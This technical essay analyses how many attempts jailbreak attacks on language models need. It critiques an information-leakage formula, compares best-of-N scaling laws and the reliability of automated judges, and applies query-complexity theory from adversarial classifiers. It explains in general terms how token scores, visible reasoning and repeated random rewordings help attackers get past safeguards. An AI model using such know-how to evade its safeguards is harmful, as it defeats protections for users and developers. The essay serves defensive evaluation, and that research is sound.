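The theory of testing also uses log2(1/ε), but divides it by a different quantity, the KL divergence. Suppose that replies follow a distribution P if the answer is yes and Q if it is no. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log2(P(z)/Q(z)) over replies z drawn from P. When the answer is yes, each reply adds this much, on average, to the base-2 logarithm of the odds on yes. The average number of replies needed to reach odds of about 1/ε to 1 is therefore about log2(1/ε) divided by the KL divergence.

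In the example with 40% errors, the KL divergence is 0.2 × log2(1.5), or 0.117 bits, which gives about 57 replies. The sequential test used 59 because it stopped at slightly stronger odds than necessary. *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses* (2019) uses the same reasoning to prove a lower bound for every sequential test with a given error rate. *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds for tests of Wald's type. As errors become rare, the average number of observations approaches log2(1/ε) divided by the smallest KL divergence between the true hypothesis and any rival.

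For a fair coin, mutual information is the average KL divergence of P and Q from their even mixture, which statisticians call the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In proving their second theorem, Kaneko and Baldwin instead state that it is the average of the KL divergences of P from Q and Q from P. In the noisy example, mutual information is 0.029 bits and the KL divergence is four times as large. When replies are perfect, mutual information is one bit but the KL divergence is infinite, because one reply rules out the wrong answer with certainty. That is why a single attempt was enough for any error rate.

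*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula is correct as an upper bound. It considers two equally likely distributions and independent observations, and proves that log2(1/ε) divided by the Jensen-Shannon divergence is always enough observations to tell the two apart with an error rate of ε. For a fair coin, this is Kaneko and Baldwin's expression. The 229 replies they present as the minimum in the example are therefore the most the attacker needs. Richter and colleagues' inequalities, combined with a standard one for KL divergence, also imply that both KL divergences are at least twice the mutual information. For very small error rates, the sequential test should therefore need on average at most about half the supposed minimum.

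The formula still scales roughly correctly in one important case, when two answers are equally likely and each reply is weak evidence. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that the number of replies needed is then log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, up to a constant factor. The Hellinger divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and when the two answers are equally likely it stays within a constant factor of the mutual information. So if a developer halves the leakage of such a signal, the attacker needs about twice as many replies, even though the formula gets the actual number wrong.

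Pensia and colleagues find that when one answer has a probability α much smaller than the other's, the rule for how many replies an attacker needs depends on the required accuracy. For an error rate somewhat below α, the number is proportional to the entropy of the prior divided by the mutual information, much as Fano's inequality suggests. The log(1/ε) rule applies fully only when the error rate is below α².

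A search among many possible targets therefore involves both finding a good candidate and confirming it. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) gives an upper bound on the total cost as the sum of two terms, which roughly correspond to these steps. The term for finding a candidate is the entropy of the prior divided by an information rate, and the term for confirming it is the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer divided by a KL divergence.

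Suppose the target is one of a million equally likely possibilities, and the attacker can ask any yes-or-no question about it and get an answer that is right 90% of the time. Finding a candidate takes about 38 replies, since each supplies at most 0.53 bits. Replies used to confirm the candidate have a KL divergence of 2.5 bits each, so cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million adds only about five replies. Under Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, the same improvement would triple the total number of replies.

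### Learning about a safeguard and getting past it

A valid bound on learning T would still not be a bound on finding a jailbreak. Kaneko and Baldwin define the minimum as the number of attempts after which the attack has probably succeeded, but their proof is about the chance of guessing T wrongly. An attacker whose prompt is refused knows for certain that the attempt failed, and so has learned T perfectly without finding a jailbreak.

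The theorem is stated to hold for any prior, so it should also cover an attacker who thinks a prompt has a 1% chance of working. This attacker can guess that the prompt will fail and be right 99% of the time without sending anything. Yet the entropy of T is only 0.08 bits and the leakage can't exceed that, so the formula requires at least 83 attempts to reach the same 1% error rate.

The formula can also underestimate the number of attempts needed. In the earlier example with 1,024 candidate prompts, exactly one of which works, an attacker who sees only success or failure needs 922 attempts for a 90% chance of success. If T is whether the first prompt works, the leakage is about 0.011 bits and the formula gives about 300 attempts.

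Part of the trouble is that the paper uses T both for a fixed property of the model that the attacker gradually learns and for a label that records whether one particular reply was harmful. An earlier version of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper assumed that each attempt produced a new, independent pair of Z and T. Under that assumption, an attacker could learn nothing useful about later values of T from earlier replies. The final version drops the assumption but keeps both meanings.

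In a jailbreak search, the unknown is which prompts work. The form of Fano's inequality that allows several right answers shows that the attacker needs about log2(1/q) bits, where q is the chance that the attacker's best guess works before any queries. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula doesn't include this number, so it gives the same minimum for a model with one obscure flaw as for a model with thousands of obvious ones, if the leakage is the same.

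Their account of what happens without leakage has a similar problem. They write that an attacker needs roughly 1/ε attempts when replies reveal almost nothing, and that even a small leak reduces this to log(1/ε). But their formula gives a number that grows without limit as the leakage approaches zero. The 1/ε figure doesn't describe independent repetition either, because the number of attempts then grows in proportion to log(1/ε), even though the attacker learns nothing from the replies. With a 1% success rate per attempt, for example, 459 attempts reduce the chance of failure to 1%, and 917 reduce it to 0.01%.

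### What the slopes measure

The close fit between leakage and attempts is the paper's most striking result, but in the jailbreak task it may partly restate how often attacks succeeded. The moderation classifier labels each attack a success or failure based on the model's answer, which the attacker can also see. If the classifier always gives the same text the same label, the answer fully determines the label. The leakage then equals the label's entropy, H2(p), where p is the success rate per attempt.

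Showing token scores or reasoning as well can't increase this leakage, because no uncertainty about the label remains. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that adding one or the other raised leakage by about half a bit. Either the success rate changed between the settings, or the estimators missed information in the text that they captured from the extra signals.

Both axes of the plot depend on the success rate, so a change in that rate would shift both. For an attacker who makes independent attempts and never learns anything, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% increases H2(p) about sevenfold and reduces the required attempts tenfold, which gives a slope of −1.18. Between 0.1% and 10%, the slope is −1.25. The slopes in the experiments were closer to −1, so changes in the success rate may not be the whole explanation. But a slope near −1 is weak evidence that attackers were exploiting leaked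 information, because attackers who exploit none would produce a similar slope.

The size of the effect fits this explanation reasonably well. If the number of attempts is inversely proportional to leakage, an extra half bit can cut it thirtyfold only if the leakage started at about 0.017 bits. That is the entropy of a 0.16% success rate, at which independent repetition takes about 600 attempts on average. Half a bit is the entropy of an 11% success rate, at which repetition takes nine. By comparison, Kaneko and Baldwin's counts fell from about a thousand to a few dozen.

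This argument doesn't apply directly to the other two tasks, where success depends on a comparison with an original text that the attacker can't see.

Kaneko and Baldwin also point out that no adaptive attack took fewer attempts than the formula's minimum. Again, the same would be true of attackers who learn nothing from the replies. At success rates between 0.1% and 1%, independent repetition takes about six to eight times as many attempts as that minimum.

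The flat slopes for non-adaptive attackers are partly a result of the study's design. These attackers ignored the token scores, so disclosing the scores could increase the estimated leakage without changing the number of attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin expected a weaker relationship for this reason. But testing theory gives no reason to think that non-adaptive attackers are exempt from logarithmic growth. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) finds that the total cost grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer under both adaptive and non-adaptive strategies, though it can grow at a lower rate under adaptive ones.

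Each method of estimating leakage aims to give a lower bound. MBZUAI calls this conservative, but for a developer it is the opposite, because the formula overstates how many attempts an attacker needs if the true leakage is higher than the estimate.

### What survives

Adaptive attackers who saw more in each reply needed far fewer attempts on all three tasks. This is the simplest finding, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. A plausible explanation is that, without token scores, an attacker has to sample many replies and count them to estimate how likely a model is to begin its reply in a certain way. Estimating a probability of 10% to within about three percentage points takes around 100 samples, while a service that returns scores can provide the number in one reply.

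The size of the effect is less certain. The abstract's figures imply a roughly thirtyfold reduction in queries when the model shows its reasoning, but the results section describes a reduction of about one order of magnitude when the attacker sees both reasoning and scores. The conclusion gives a fall from "thousands of queries to tens", although each search was capped at 2,000 queries. The true length of a search that reaches the cap is unknown, so any average that counts it as 2,000 or leaves it out will be too low.

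Kaneko and Baldwin's test of visible reasoning also changed more than what the attacker could see. They got reasoning from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models by prompting them to think step by step, which changes how a model produces its answer and may change how often it refuses. A better-controlled experiment would have the model reason in every condition and hide the reasoning from some attackers.

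The measure of success was also lenient, because a moderation classifier can flag a reply for its subject even if the reply is useless to an attacker. Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can change a success rate enormously. Richer feedback might reduce the number of attempts needed to get a useful answer by a very different factor than the number needed to get a flagged one.

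Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly models choose their words. When replies were less random, estimated leakage was lower and attacks were longer, and MBZUAI suggests reducing randomness as one way to offset disclosing scores or reasoning. The theory gives no general reason to expect less randomness to reduce leakage. In the coin example, the errors in the replies are a form of randomness, and removing them would raise the leakage from 0.029 bits to one bit. The effect of randomness on leakage probably depends on the model and the attack.

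The number of attempts also depends on how the attacker uses each reply. Richter and colleagues compare an observer who weighs the full strength of each piece of evidence with one who reduces each piece to a yes-or-no verdict and takes a majority vote. The number of observations they can guarantee is enough is inversely proportional to the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the first observer, and to its square for the second. When signals are weak, a crude attacker may therefore need many more attempts than a careful one who sees the same replies. A developer who measures only how long crude attacks take could underestimate how much the replies reveal.

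Developers can reasonably use leakage to compare two designs of the same service, but they shouldn't convert it into a number of safe attempts. In the noisy coin example, an attacker can learn the answer with 99% confidence by taking a simple majority vote over 133 attempts, but the formula gives a minimum of 229. A developer who trusted the formula might allow 150 attempts per account, believing that was too few for an attacker to reach that confidence.

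## The view that cost depends on chance success over many attempts

An attacker can also ignore what each reply reveals, reword the request at random and try again. Researchers who study this approach measure how the attack success rate at N, the share of requests that get past the safeguards within N attempts, grows with N. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that, for a wide range of models, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly as a power of N. On this view, the number of attempts a jailbreak takes depends on how often a random rewording succeeds and how much that rate differs between requests.

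Tests of this kind show how many attempts are enough for an attacker with no skill, but not the minimum for one who learns from the replies.

### Why varied requests give a power law

If every request had the same success rate per attempt, p, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts would be (1−p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. In practice, success rates vary widely between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α/(α+β).

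Near zero, the share of requests with a success rate below some small x is proportional to x^α. After N attempts, most requests with rates well above 1/N have broken and most with rates well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with rates below 1/N, which is proportional to N^−α. Averaging (1−p)^N over the whole distribution gives the exact result:

S(N) = Γ(α+β)Γ(β+N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α+β+N)).

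Here S(N) is the unbroken share and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(n) = (n−1)! for positive whole numbers n. As N grows, S(N) approaches a constant times N^−α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 50, the mean success rate is about 1%. After 100 attempts on each request, 58% of requests remain unbroken, and after 1,000 attempts 22% do. If every request had the mean rate, those shares would be 37% and 0.005%. Breaking 99% of requests takes about half a million attempts on each when the rates vary, but only 463 when they are all equal.

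Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, so the remaining requests are increasingly hard ones, even though the safeguards don't get stronger during the test. In the Beta model, after N failed attempts on a request, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α+β+N). In the example, this chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.33% after 100 failures and 0.05% after 1,000. An attacker who has failed a thousand times on one request has good reason to switch to another.

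When α is 1 or less, the mean number of attempts needed to break a request is infinite. The mean is the sum of S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on, and terms that shrink as slowly as N^−α add up without limit. In the example, the mean is infinite even though half of all requests break within about 150 attempts. An evaluator who averaged over a real list of requests would get a finite number, but it would mostly reflect the few hardest requests and would tend to rise as the list got longer. Feng and colleagues find that α is often below 1, so a developer using their model should report the median or the whole curve.

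### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. Feng and colleagues instead make a small number, n, on each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then extrapolate from the unbroken share measured at n:

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran all twelve combinations of three automated ways of producing prompts, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its error is larger because it assigns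 a rate of zero to any request for which the first 100 attempts all fail, and so predicts that no later attempt will succeed.

The tests also show that a single-attempt score can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate after 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in how success rates vary across requests.

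An average error of 1.66 points is small, but the errors are larger relative to the share of requests that remain unbroken, which is the share that matters for a well-protected model. In one combination the true success rate was 98.66% and the prediction was 96.37%, so the predicted number of unbroken requests was nearly three times the true number. The prediction was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one, so a developer who relied on it would usually have thought the model somewhat safer than it was.

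The extrapolation formula can be solved for the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of how many are needed to reach a chosen success rate. Cutting the unbroken share tenfold takes ten times as many attempts when α = 1 and a hundred times as many when α = 0.5. Risk therefore grows more slowly when α is small, although Feng and colleagues write that it grows rapidly.

The formula also assumes that n is large compared with β. In the example with β = 50, extrapolating from 100 attempts gives an unbroken share of 18% at 1,000, but the true figure is 22%. Feng and colleagues remove this error with a correction that amounts to adding roughly β to both n and N. They consider it unnecessary for most of their data because β was usually below 2. But with α below 1 and β below 2, a large share of single attempts usually succeeds, and the method may work much less well on a strong safeguard. If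 α were 0.5 and β were 5,000, the mean success rate would be 0.01%, and 100 attempts on each of 159 requests would produce only one or two successes in total, too few for any estimator to recover the shape of the distribution.

### Does the power law give way to an exponential?

The power law depends on having some requests with success rates arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens without them. Suppose that even on the best-protected requests, the chance of a safe reply is at most e^−μ. After k attempts, the unbroken share is then approximately

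C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν),

where C is a constant and ν depends on how many requests lie close to that limit. If μ is zero, this is a power law. If μ is positive, the exponential factor eventually dominates. For instance, if every request has at least a 10% chance of breaking at each attempt, no more than 0.5% can remain after 50 attempts.

Halder and colleagues sampled repeated replies from models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with and without adversarial text added to the requests. Without it, the share of requests still unbroken fell with more attempts at close to a power law. With it, the share for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell much faster, and the best-protected requests got a safe reply only about 90% of the time. The share for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even with adversarial text. To explain the change, they use the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered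 interactions, and treat adversarial text as a magnetic field that pulls the model towards unsafe replies. They derive a power law when the field is weak and an exponential when it is strong.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. Its model also comes from physics, but from the study of how a particle escapes a trap. Each request has a fixed barrier created by the AI model's training, and each random variation of the request adds another barrier of random height. Across requests, the logarithm of the success rate then roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely well-protected requests than any Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls faster than any fixed power of N. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the curve keeps getting steeper and never becomes a straight line.

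The main experiment used 400 harmful requests and two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Biroli fitted the trap model and, for comparison, a Beta model like Feng and colleagues' to 100 variations of each request, then checked their predictions against a separate run of 10,000 variations. On average, the trap model's prediction of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models, while the Beta model's was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

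The local exponent directly measures the steepness of the curve. It is the percentage by which the unbroken share falls when the number of attempts rises by 1%. The table gives Biroli's measurements for the 7-billion-parameter model under two automated judges, and the values for the earlier Beta example.

| Attempts | Granite Guardian as judge | HarmBench classifier as judge | Beta example (α = 0.5, β = 50) |
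|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The measured exponents keep rising over this range, which rules out a pure power law but is consistent with a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution's local exponent also rises at first, roughly as αN/(β+N), before it levels off at α. With α = 0.7 and β = 200, this formula comes within about 0.05 of every value in the HarmBench column. In the experiment, a Beta curve fitted to the first 100 attempts extrapolates less well than the trap model. It is still unknown whether the exponent eventually levels off.

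The choice between the trap model and a Beta model matters a great deal for long searches. Biroli's trap-model fit for the 7-billion-parameter model, counting only replies that both judges called harmful, implies that 73% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and 39% after 1,000. A Beta model can match both figures. The two models then separate slowly, with 12% unbroken in the trap model and 19% in the Beta model after 10,000 attempts, and 0.1% and 4% after a million. Their means also differ. In the trap model, a typical request has a success rate of about 1 in 850, and the mean number of attempts is finite, at about 10,600. In the matching Beta model, α is about 0.34, so the mean is infinite.

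### What would settle the disagreement

Biroli replies to Halder and colleagues that any finite list of requests eventually produces exponential decay, because every list has a hardest request. Once the others have broken, the unbroken share depends on that request alone and falls by a constant factor with each attempt. Both sides therefore expect test curves to bend, but they disagree about whether the bend reflects the model or the length of the list.

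An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by adding requests to the list. If the model itself has a minimum failure rate, the bend should stay at about the same number of attempts however long the list gets. If the bend comes from the hardest request on the list, it should move to a higher number of attempts, because a longer list probably contains a harder request. In a Beta model with α = 0.5, doubling the list should quadruple that number.

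Biroli ran a version of this test on random subsets of the 400 requests, and the bend moved to the right as the subsets grew. This supports the finite-list explanation for Biroli's data. It is weaker evidence about Halder and colleagues' experiments, which used adversarial text optimised to cause unsafe replies. A strong enough attack might leave every request with a substantial chance of failure, in which case their exponential would be real. The same subset test on their data could help show whether it is, though they note that numerical limits affected their curves once the unbroken share reached about 1 in 1,000.

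Distinguishing the Beta and trap models would require running tens of thousands of attempts on a large set of requests to see whether the local exponent levels off. The attempts should also be ones that a black-box attacker could make. Biroli's 10,000-variation runs added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which requires access to the model. A smaller check with random changes to the text fitted the trap model well, but covered only 100 variations of 100 requests. None of Biroli's target models had more than 9 billion parameters, and none had the additional classifiers or account enforcement of a commercial service. Feng and colleagues' errors drift towards underestimating success, as they would if the curve steepened the way Biroli describes, but a dozen combinations at a single N are weak evidence.

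### Judges that see successes where there are none

These experiments produce too many replies for people to read, so automated judges classify them as harmful or harmless. A low false-positive rate hardly affects a test with a single attempt, but it can determine the result of a test with many. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random. The chance that the test records at least one success is 63% after 100 replies and over 99% after 500. To measure success within N attempts, an evaluator needs a judge whose false-positive rate is far below 1/N.

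The measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In the repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the rate was 100% under the crude check, 80% under a trained classifier, 50% under the stricter check, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

False positives can also produce a curve like the exponential that Halder and colleagues describe, because they give every request a minimum rate of apparent success. This may have happened in Biroli's data. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the bend appeared after about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian was the judge. When the stricter HarmBench classifier judged the same replies, there was no bend within 10,000 attempts. Biroli then labelled 500 replies by hand. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the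 97 confidently labelled replies that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. Granite Guardian was wrongly flagging about 1.4% of replies to those requests, enough to record a false success after about 70 attempts on average, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. The subset test also used Granite Guardian's labels, so its results partly reflect how the judge's errors vary between requests.

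Overall, people would have agreed with only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. Biroli repeated the extrapolation with the stricter labels and found that the trap model still predicted better than the Beta model, so the main result doesn't depend on the weaker judge.

Missed successes usually distort an extrapolation less. A judge that overlooks half of all harmful replies at random halves every success rate, which stretches the curve over twice as many attempts but keeps its shape. But the misses may be numerous. In Biroli's check, 3 of 96 replies that both judges had labelled harmless were at least partly harmful. If that proportion held for all 3.8 million such replies in the run, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful replies, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. The sample is small, and the true figure could be much lower,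 but even at 1%, the bottom of Biroli's confidence interval, they would have missed more than they caught.

An extrapolation can be accurate even if the judge's verdicts are wrong. Feng and colleagues treat the prompt, the reply and the verdict together as one random attempt, and they check their predictions against the same judge's verdicts. Their method therefore predicts that judge's verdicts over 1,000 attempts, including the mistaken ones.

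### Attempts that share their luck

The formulas also assume that attempts on a given request are independent, which isn't true when an evaluator collects several replies to the same prompt. Suppose that 5% of a request's variations always work and the rest never do. Twenty different variations have a 64% chance of including one that works, but twenty replies to a single variation have only a 5% chance of including a success. Biroli proves that, for any request, replies to one variation are at least as likely to all fail as the same number of replies to separate variations. In the main experiment, Biroli collected 30,000 replies for each request from 100 variations, so they contain much less information about rare successes than 30,000 independent attempts would.

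Success rates can also change during a search. If retraining or account restrictions make later attempts less likely to succeed, a curve measured on a fixed model with no account limits will overstate the attacker's chance of success. If a service relaxed a classifier because it was blocking too many honest users, the curve would understate that chance.

### One success or several

The attack success rate at N counts a request as broken after a single success, but some attackers need more, such as a prompt that works every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested a stricter standard, counting a jailbreak only if the judge returns a harmful verdict ten times in a row. Across eleven combinations of attacks, models and judges, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. One method's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

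The drop in success rates came from the judges, not the jailbreaks. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's decisions, the rates after one verdict and after ten were identical. Requiring ten positive verdicts in a row removes some false positives but also discards real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful reply 90% of the time, the reply has only a 35% chance of passing all ten checks. The experiments used ten requests, so a single changed result moves a success rate by ten percentage points.

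Other attackers need answers to several requests, and the number of attempts they need then depends heavily on how much success rates vary between requests. In the Beta example with α = 0.5 and β = 50, an attacker has an even chance of breaking one particular request within about 150 attempts. An attacker who needs any one of ten independently chosen requests has a better than even chance after eight attempts on each, or 80 in total. But an attacker who needs all ten has only a 9% chance after 1,000 attempts on each, and must be prepared to make up to about 11,000 on each for an even chance. If every request had the mean success rate, 1,000 attempts on each would break all ten almost every time. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this difficulty, because the attacker would no longer have to break the hardest request separately.

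## The view that cost depends on structure and prior knowledge

Suppose two safeguards each fail on one prompt in a thousand. The first fails on every request written in a certain unusual style and on nothing else. The second has failures scattered at random, so slightly rewording a successful prompt usually stops it from working. An attacker who tries random prompts needs about a thousand attempts on average to get past either one. With the first safeguard, an attacker who notices the weak style can use it for every later request, and one who already knew about it succeeds on the first attempt. With the second, each new request takes about another thousand attempts.

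In this example, an attempt is equally likely to succeed against either safeguard, and the most that a yes-or-no reply could reveal is also the same. Some theorists therefore hold that these two numbers are not enough to determine how many attempts an attack takes, which also depends on how the safeguard's errors are arranged and what the attacker already knows about them. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula includes neither of these factors. The most developed version of this view comes from research on classifiers that small changes to an input can fool.

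### Comparing the attacker with one who knows everything

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of one scale. The scale runs from an attacker who makes no queries and knows nothing about the particular classifier to one who makes unlimited queries and eventually knows all of it. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as a white-box attacker.

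In this setting, a learning algorithm uses a random sample to train a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, and every input has a definite correct label. The attacker may move each input by at most a distance ε. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs that the classifier would get wrong after some permitted move. A white-box attacker can achieve this full share. A black-box attacker asks N yes-or-no questions about the classifier's labels and must then commit to a rule for moving every input. The query complexity is the smallest N that lets some attacker reach at least half the adversarial risk, with a probability of at least 99% over the training samples.

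This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training sample and any random choices made during training. An attacker who had those as well could build an identical classifier and would need no queries.

Let q be the highest probability, over training samples and random choices, that any one rule fixed in advance succeeds, and let κ be the probability of failure that the attacker will accept. Głuch and Urbanke prove that

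N ≥ log2((1−κ) / q).

This is the 2^N·q bound from the earlier discussion of what can be proved about any search, in different notation. The theorem needs two-valued replies and a classifier that stays fixed during the attack. It doesn't depend on how the training data are generated or on setting the target at half the white-box success.

Głuch and Urbanke describe the bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary, which separates inputs that the classifier labels one way from inputs that it labels the other. Their rule of thumb is that higher entropy is better for the defender. But the theorem depends only on the attacker's most promising rule, and q can be high even when entropy is high, as in the earlier example of an attacker with a good hunch. If every training run reproduces one particular flaw, q is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, however unpredictable the rest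 of the boundary is.

### Two lines and a nearest neighbour

Their clearest example uses two parallel lines of length m, a distance z apart, with a different class of data on each line. The training sample has about 2m points, roughly one per unit of length on each line. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training point. It makes errors where one line happens to have a wide gap between training points, because an input in the middle of the gap may be closer to a training point on the other line.

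The attacker may move inputs by up to z/10. According to the proof, such a move can work only where the gap is at least about 1.79z wide. Wide gaps appear in random places, and a query in one stretch of the line gives no information about distant stretches. A rule fixed in advance could do as well as one tailored to the actual gaps only by luck in a great many separate stretches, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as m grows. Taking the logarithm of that probability gives a minimum number of queries proportional to m.

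For contrast, they consider an algorithm that separates the same data with a straight line. An attacker can use binary search to find two points on that line, which determine the whole line, so they expect the number of queries not to grow with m. Both algorithms use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from how each one arranges its errors.

The nearest-neighbour result requires the attacker to reach a share 1−λ of the white-box success, where λ depends on z and may be small, rather than the paper's usual target of half. Without any queries, an attacker can push every input straight towards the opposite line and will hit some of the gaps by chance. For z = 5, a rough calculation from the formulas in the proof suggests that this already achieves about 70% of the white-box success, so an attacker who needed only half would need no queries. The length of the lines also makes no difference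 to an attacker who wants a single error. At the same spacing, a random input pushed this way fools the classifier about once in 8,000 tries, however large m is. Exploiting nearly all the errors takes more queries as m grows, but someone looking for a jailbreak may need only one error.

Głuch and Urbanke also cite an experiment in which a small neural network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate was 10^−20, but small changes to the inputs could still make it misclassify about half of them. Someone testing random points would need about 10^20 attempts to find an error. However, the network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be described completely with about 500^2, or 250,000, numbers. Głuch and Urbanke expect that roughly that many queries would be enough for a successful attack, though they don't prove it. For a simplified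 version of the problem, they prove that an attack needs at least a number of queries proportional to the number of dimensions.

### Witness sets and perfect attackers

An outside inspector checking a classifier faces much the same problem as an attacker. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) examines when someone who can only query a classifier can measure how much of its input is vulnerable to small changes. The answer depends on the kind of classifier and the shape of the permitted changes.

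When a classifier divides a plane with a straight line and the permitted changes to an input form a diamond around that input, five queries are enough to determine whether the input is vulnerable. The queries test the input and the diamond's four corners. This works because a line that separates the input from any point in the diamond also separates it from at least one corner. Ashtiani and colleagues use the term "witness set" for a set of points whose labels reveal whether a particular input is vulnerable, whichever classifier of the given kind is used.

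If the permitted changes form a circle instead, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line might cut off a sliver of the circle between the points the inspector tried. A finite number is enough again if the inspector tolerates a small margin of error. For example, if attacks that reach up to 1% beyond the circle may count either way, the inspector needs only a ring of 23 queries around the input. But even a tolerant inspector fails against some very simple classifiers. If a classifier gives one label everywhere except at a single hidden point, the inspector can never rule out that the point lies somewhere untested.

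Witness sets also limit attackers. Ashtiani and colleagues call an attacker perfect if it finds a successful change for every input that has one. If a perfect attacker chooses all its queries in advance, the answers must reveal whether each input is vulnerable, so those queries form a witness set. Such an attacker therefore cannot exist where there is no finite witness set.

Their main theorem is that if a perfect attacker needs only a fixed number of queries per input, and queries only permitted changes to that input, then learning a robust classifier takes only modestly more data than learning an ordinary one. A developer could add the attacker's queries to the training data, which would grow by only a constant factor. Any classifier that labelled the enlarged data correctly would resist every permitted change to the original inputs. The theorem assumes that some classifier of the chosen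 kind makes no errors even under attack, and that a small subset of any training sample is enough to reconstruct a suitable classifier of that kind.

The theorem also implies that if robust learning needs a great deal of data, then under the same assumptions no attacker can be perfect with so few queries. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may therefore matter less in practice, since the remaining errors will be hard to find. That is too optimistic for jailbreaks, because the theorem only rules out finding every error in every classifier of a given kind with so few queries. An attacker could still need few queries to find one error in one deployed system.

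### From small changes to free text

The counting argument behind Głuch and Urbanke's theorem also applies to language models because it uses no geometry. A prompt replaces the rule for moving inputs, and the unknown is how training happened to set up the safeguards.

The results about lines, circles and spheres don't apply to jailbreaks, because they rely on a distance between inputs and a limit on how far the attacker may move, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. Restricting the attacker to small edits of a request would exclude most of what people try. The theory also assumes that every input has a correct label, but developers and users often disagree about whether a borderline request should be answered. Ashtiani and colleagues' hidden point is a closer analogy, because a safeguard might fail on one long, strange prompt that resembles no other, and no realistic number of tests would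 reveal it.

Another difference is the source of the attacker's uncertainty. In Głuch and Urbanke's model, it comes entirely from the training sample and random choices, which matter little if every training run produces the same weakness. A developer could test for shared weaknesses by training a safeguard several times with different data and random seeds, having a red team find jailbreaks for some versions, and trying them on the rest. The highest success rate of any one prompt on the unseen versions would give a rough lower estimate of q for an attacker who has a similar system to practise on. None of the theorems here gives that number for a commercial model.

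Defenders can also add randomness on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke describe a method that does this for any accurate classifier while at most doubling its ordinary error rate. The number of queries an attacker is guaranteed to need is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the size of the permitted change, where d is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, the permitted change must be well below a hundredth of that distance for the guarantee to be useful. The guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who may rewrite the whole input.

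Even an unpredictable boundary gives limited protection if the replies are informative. With 1,000 bits of uncertainty and one bit per reply, an attacker needs at least about 1,000 attempts, which a script could make quickly. Structure and prior knowledge determine how much an attacker has to learn, but how long this takes also depends on how much each reply reveals.

### Knowledge gained elsewhere

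Attackers can learn a lot before they send anything by reading published jailbreaks, studying a developer's earlier models, or practising on a similar model that they run themselves. Mathematically, this preparation raises q before the first attempt. Preparation that multiplies q by 2^k is worth k bits, so ten bits multiply q by 1,024.

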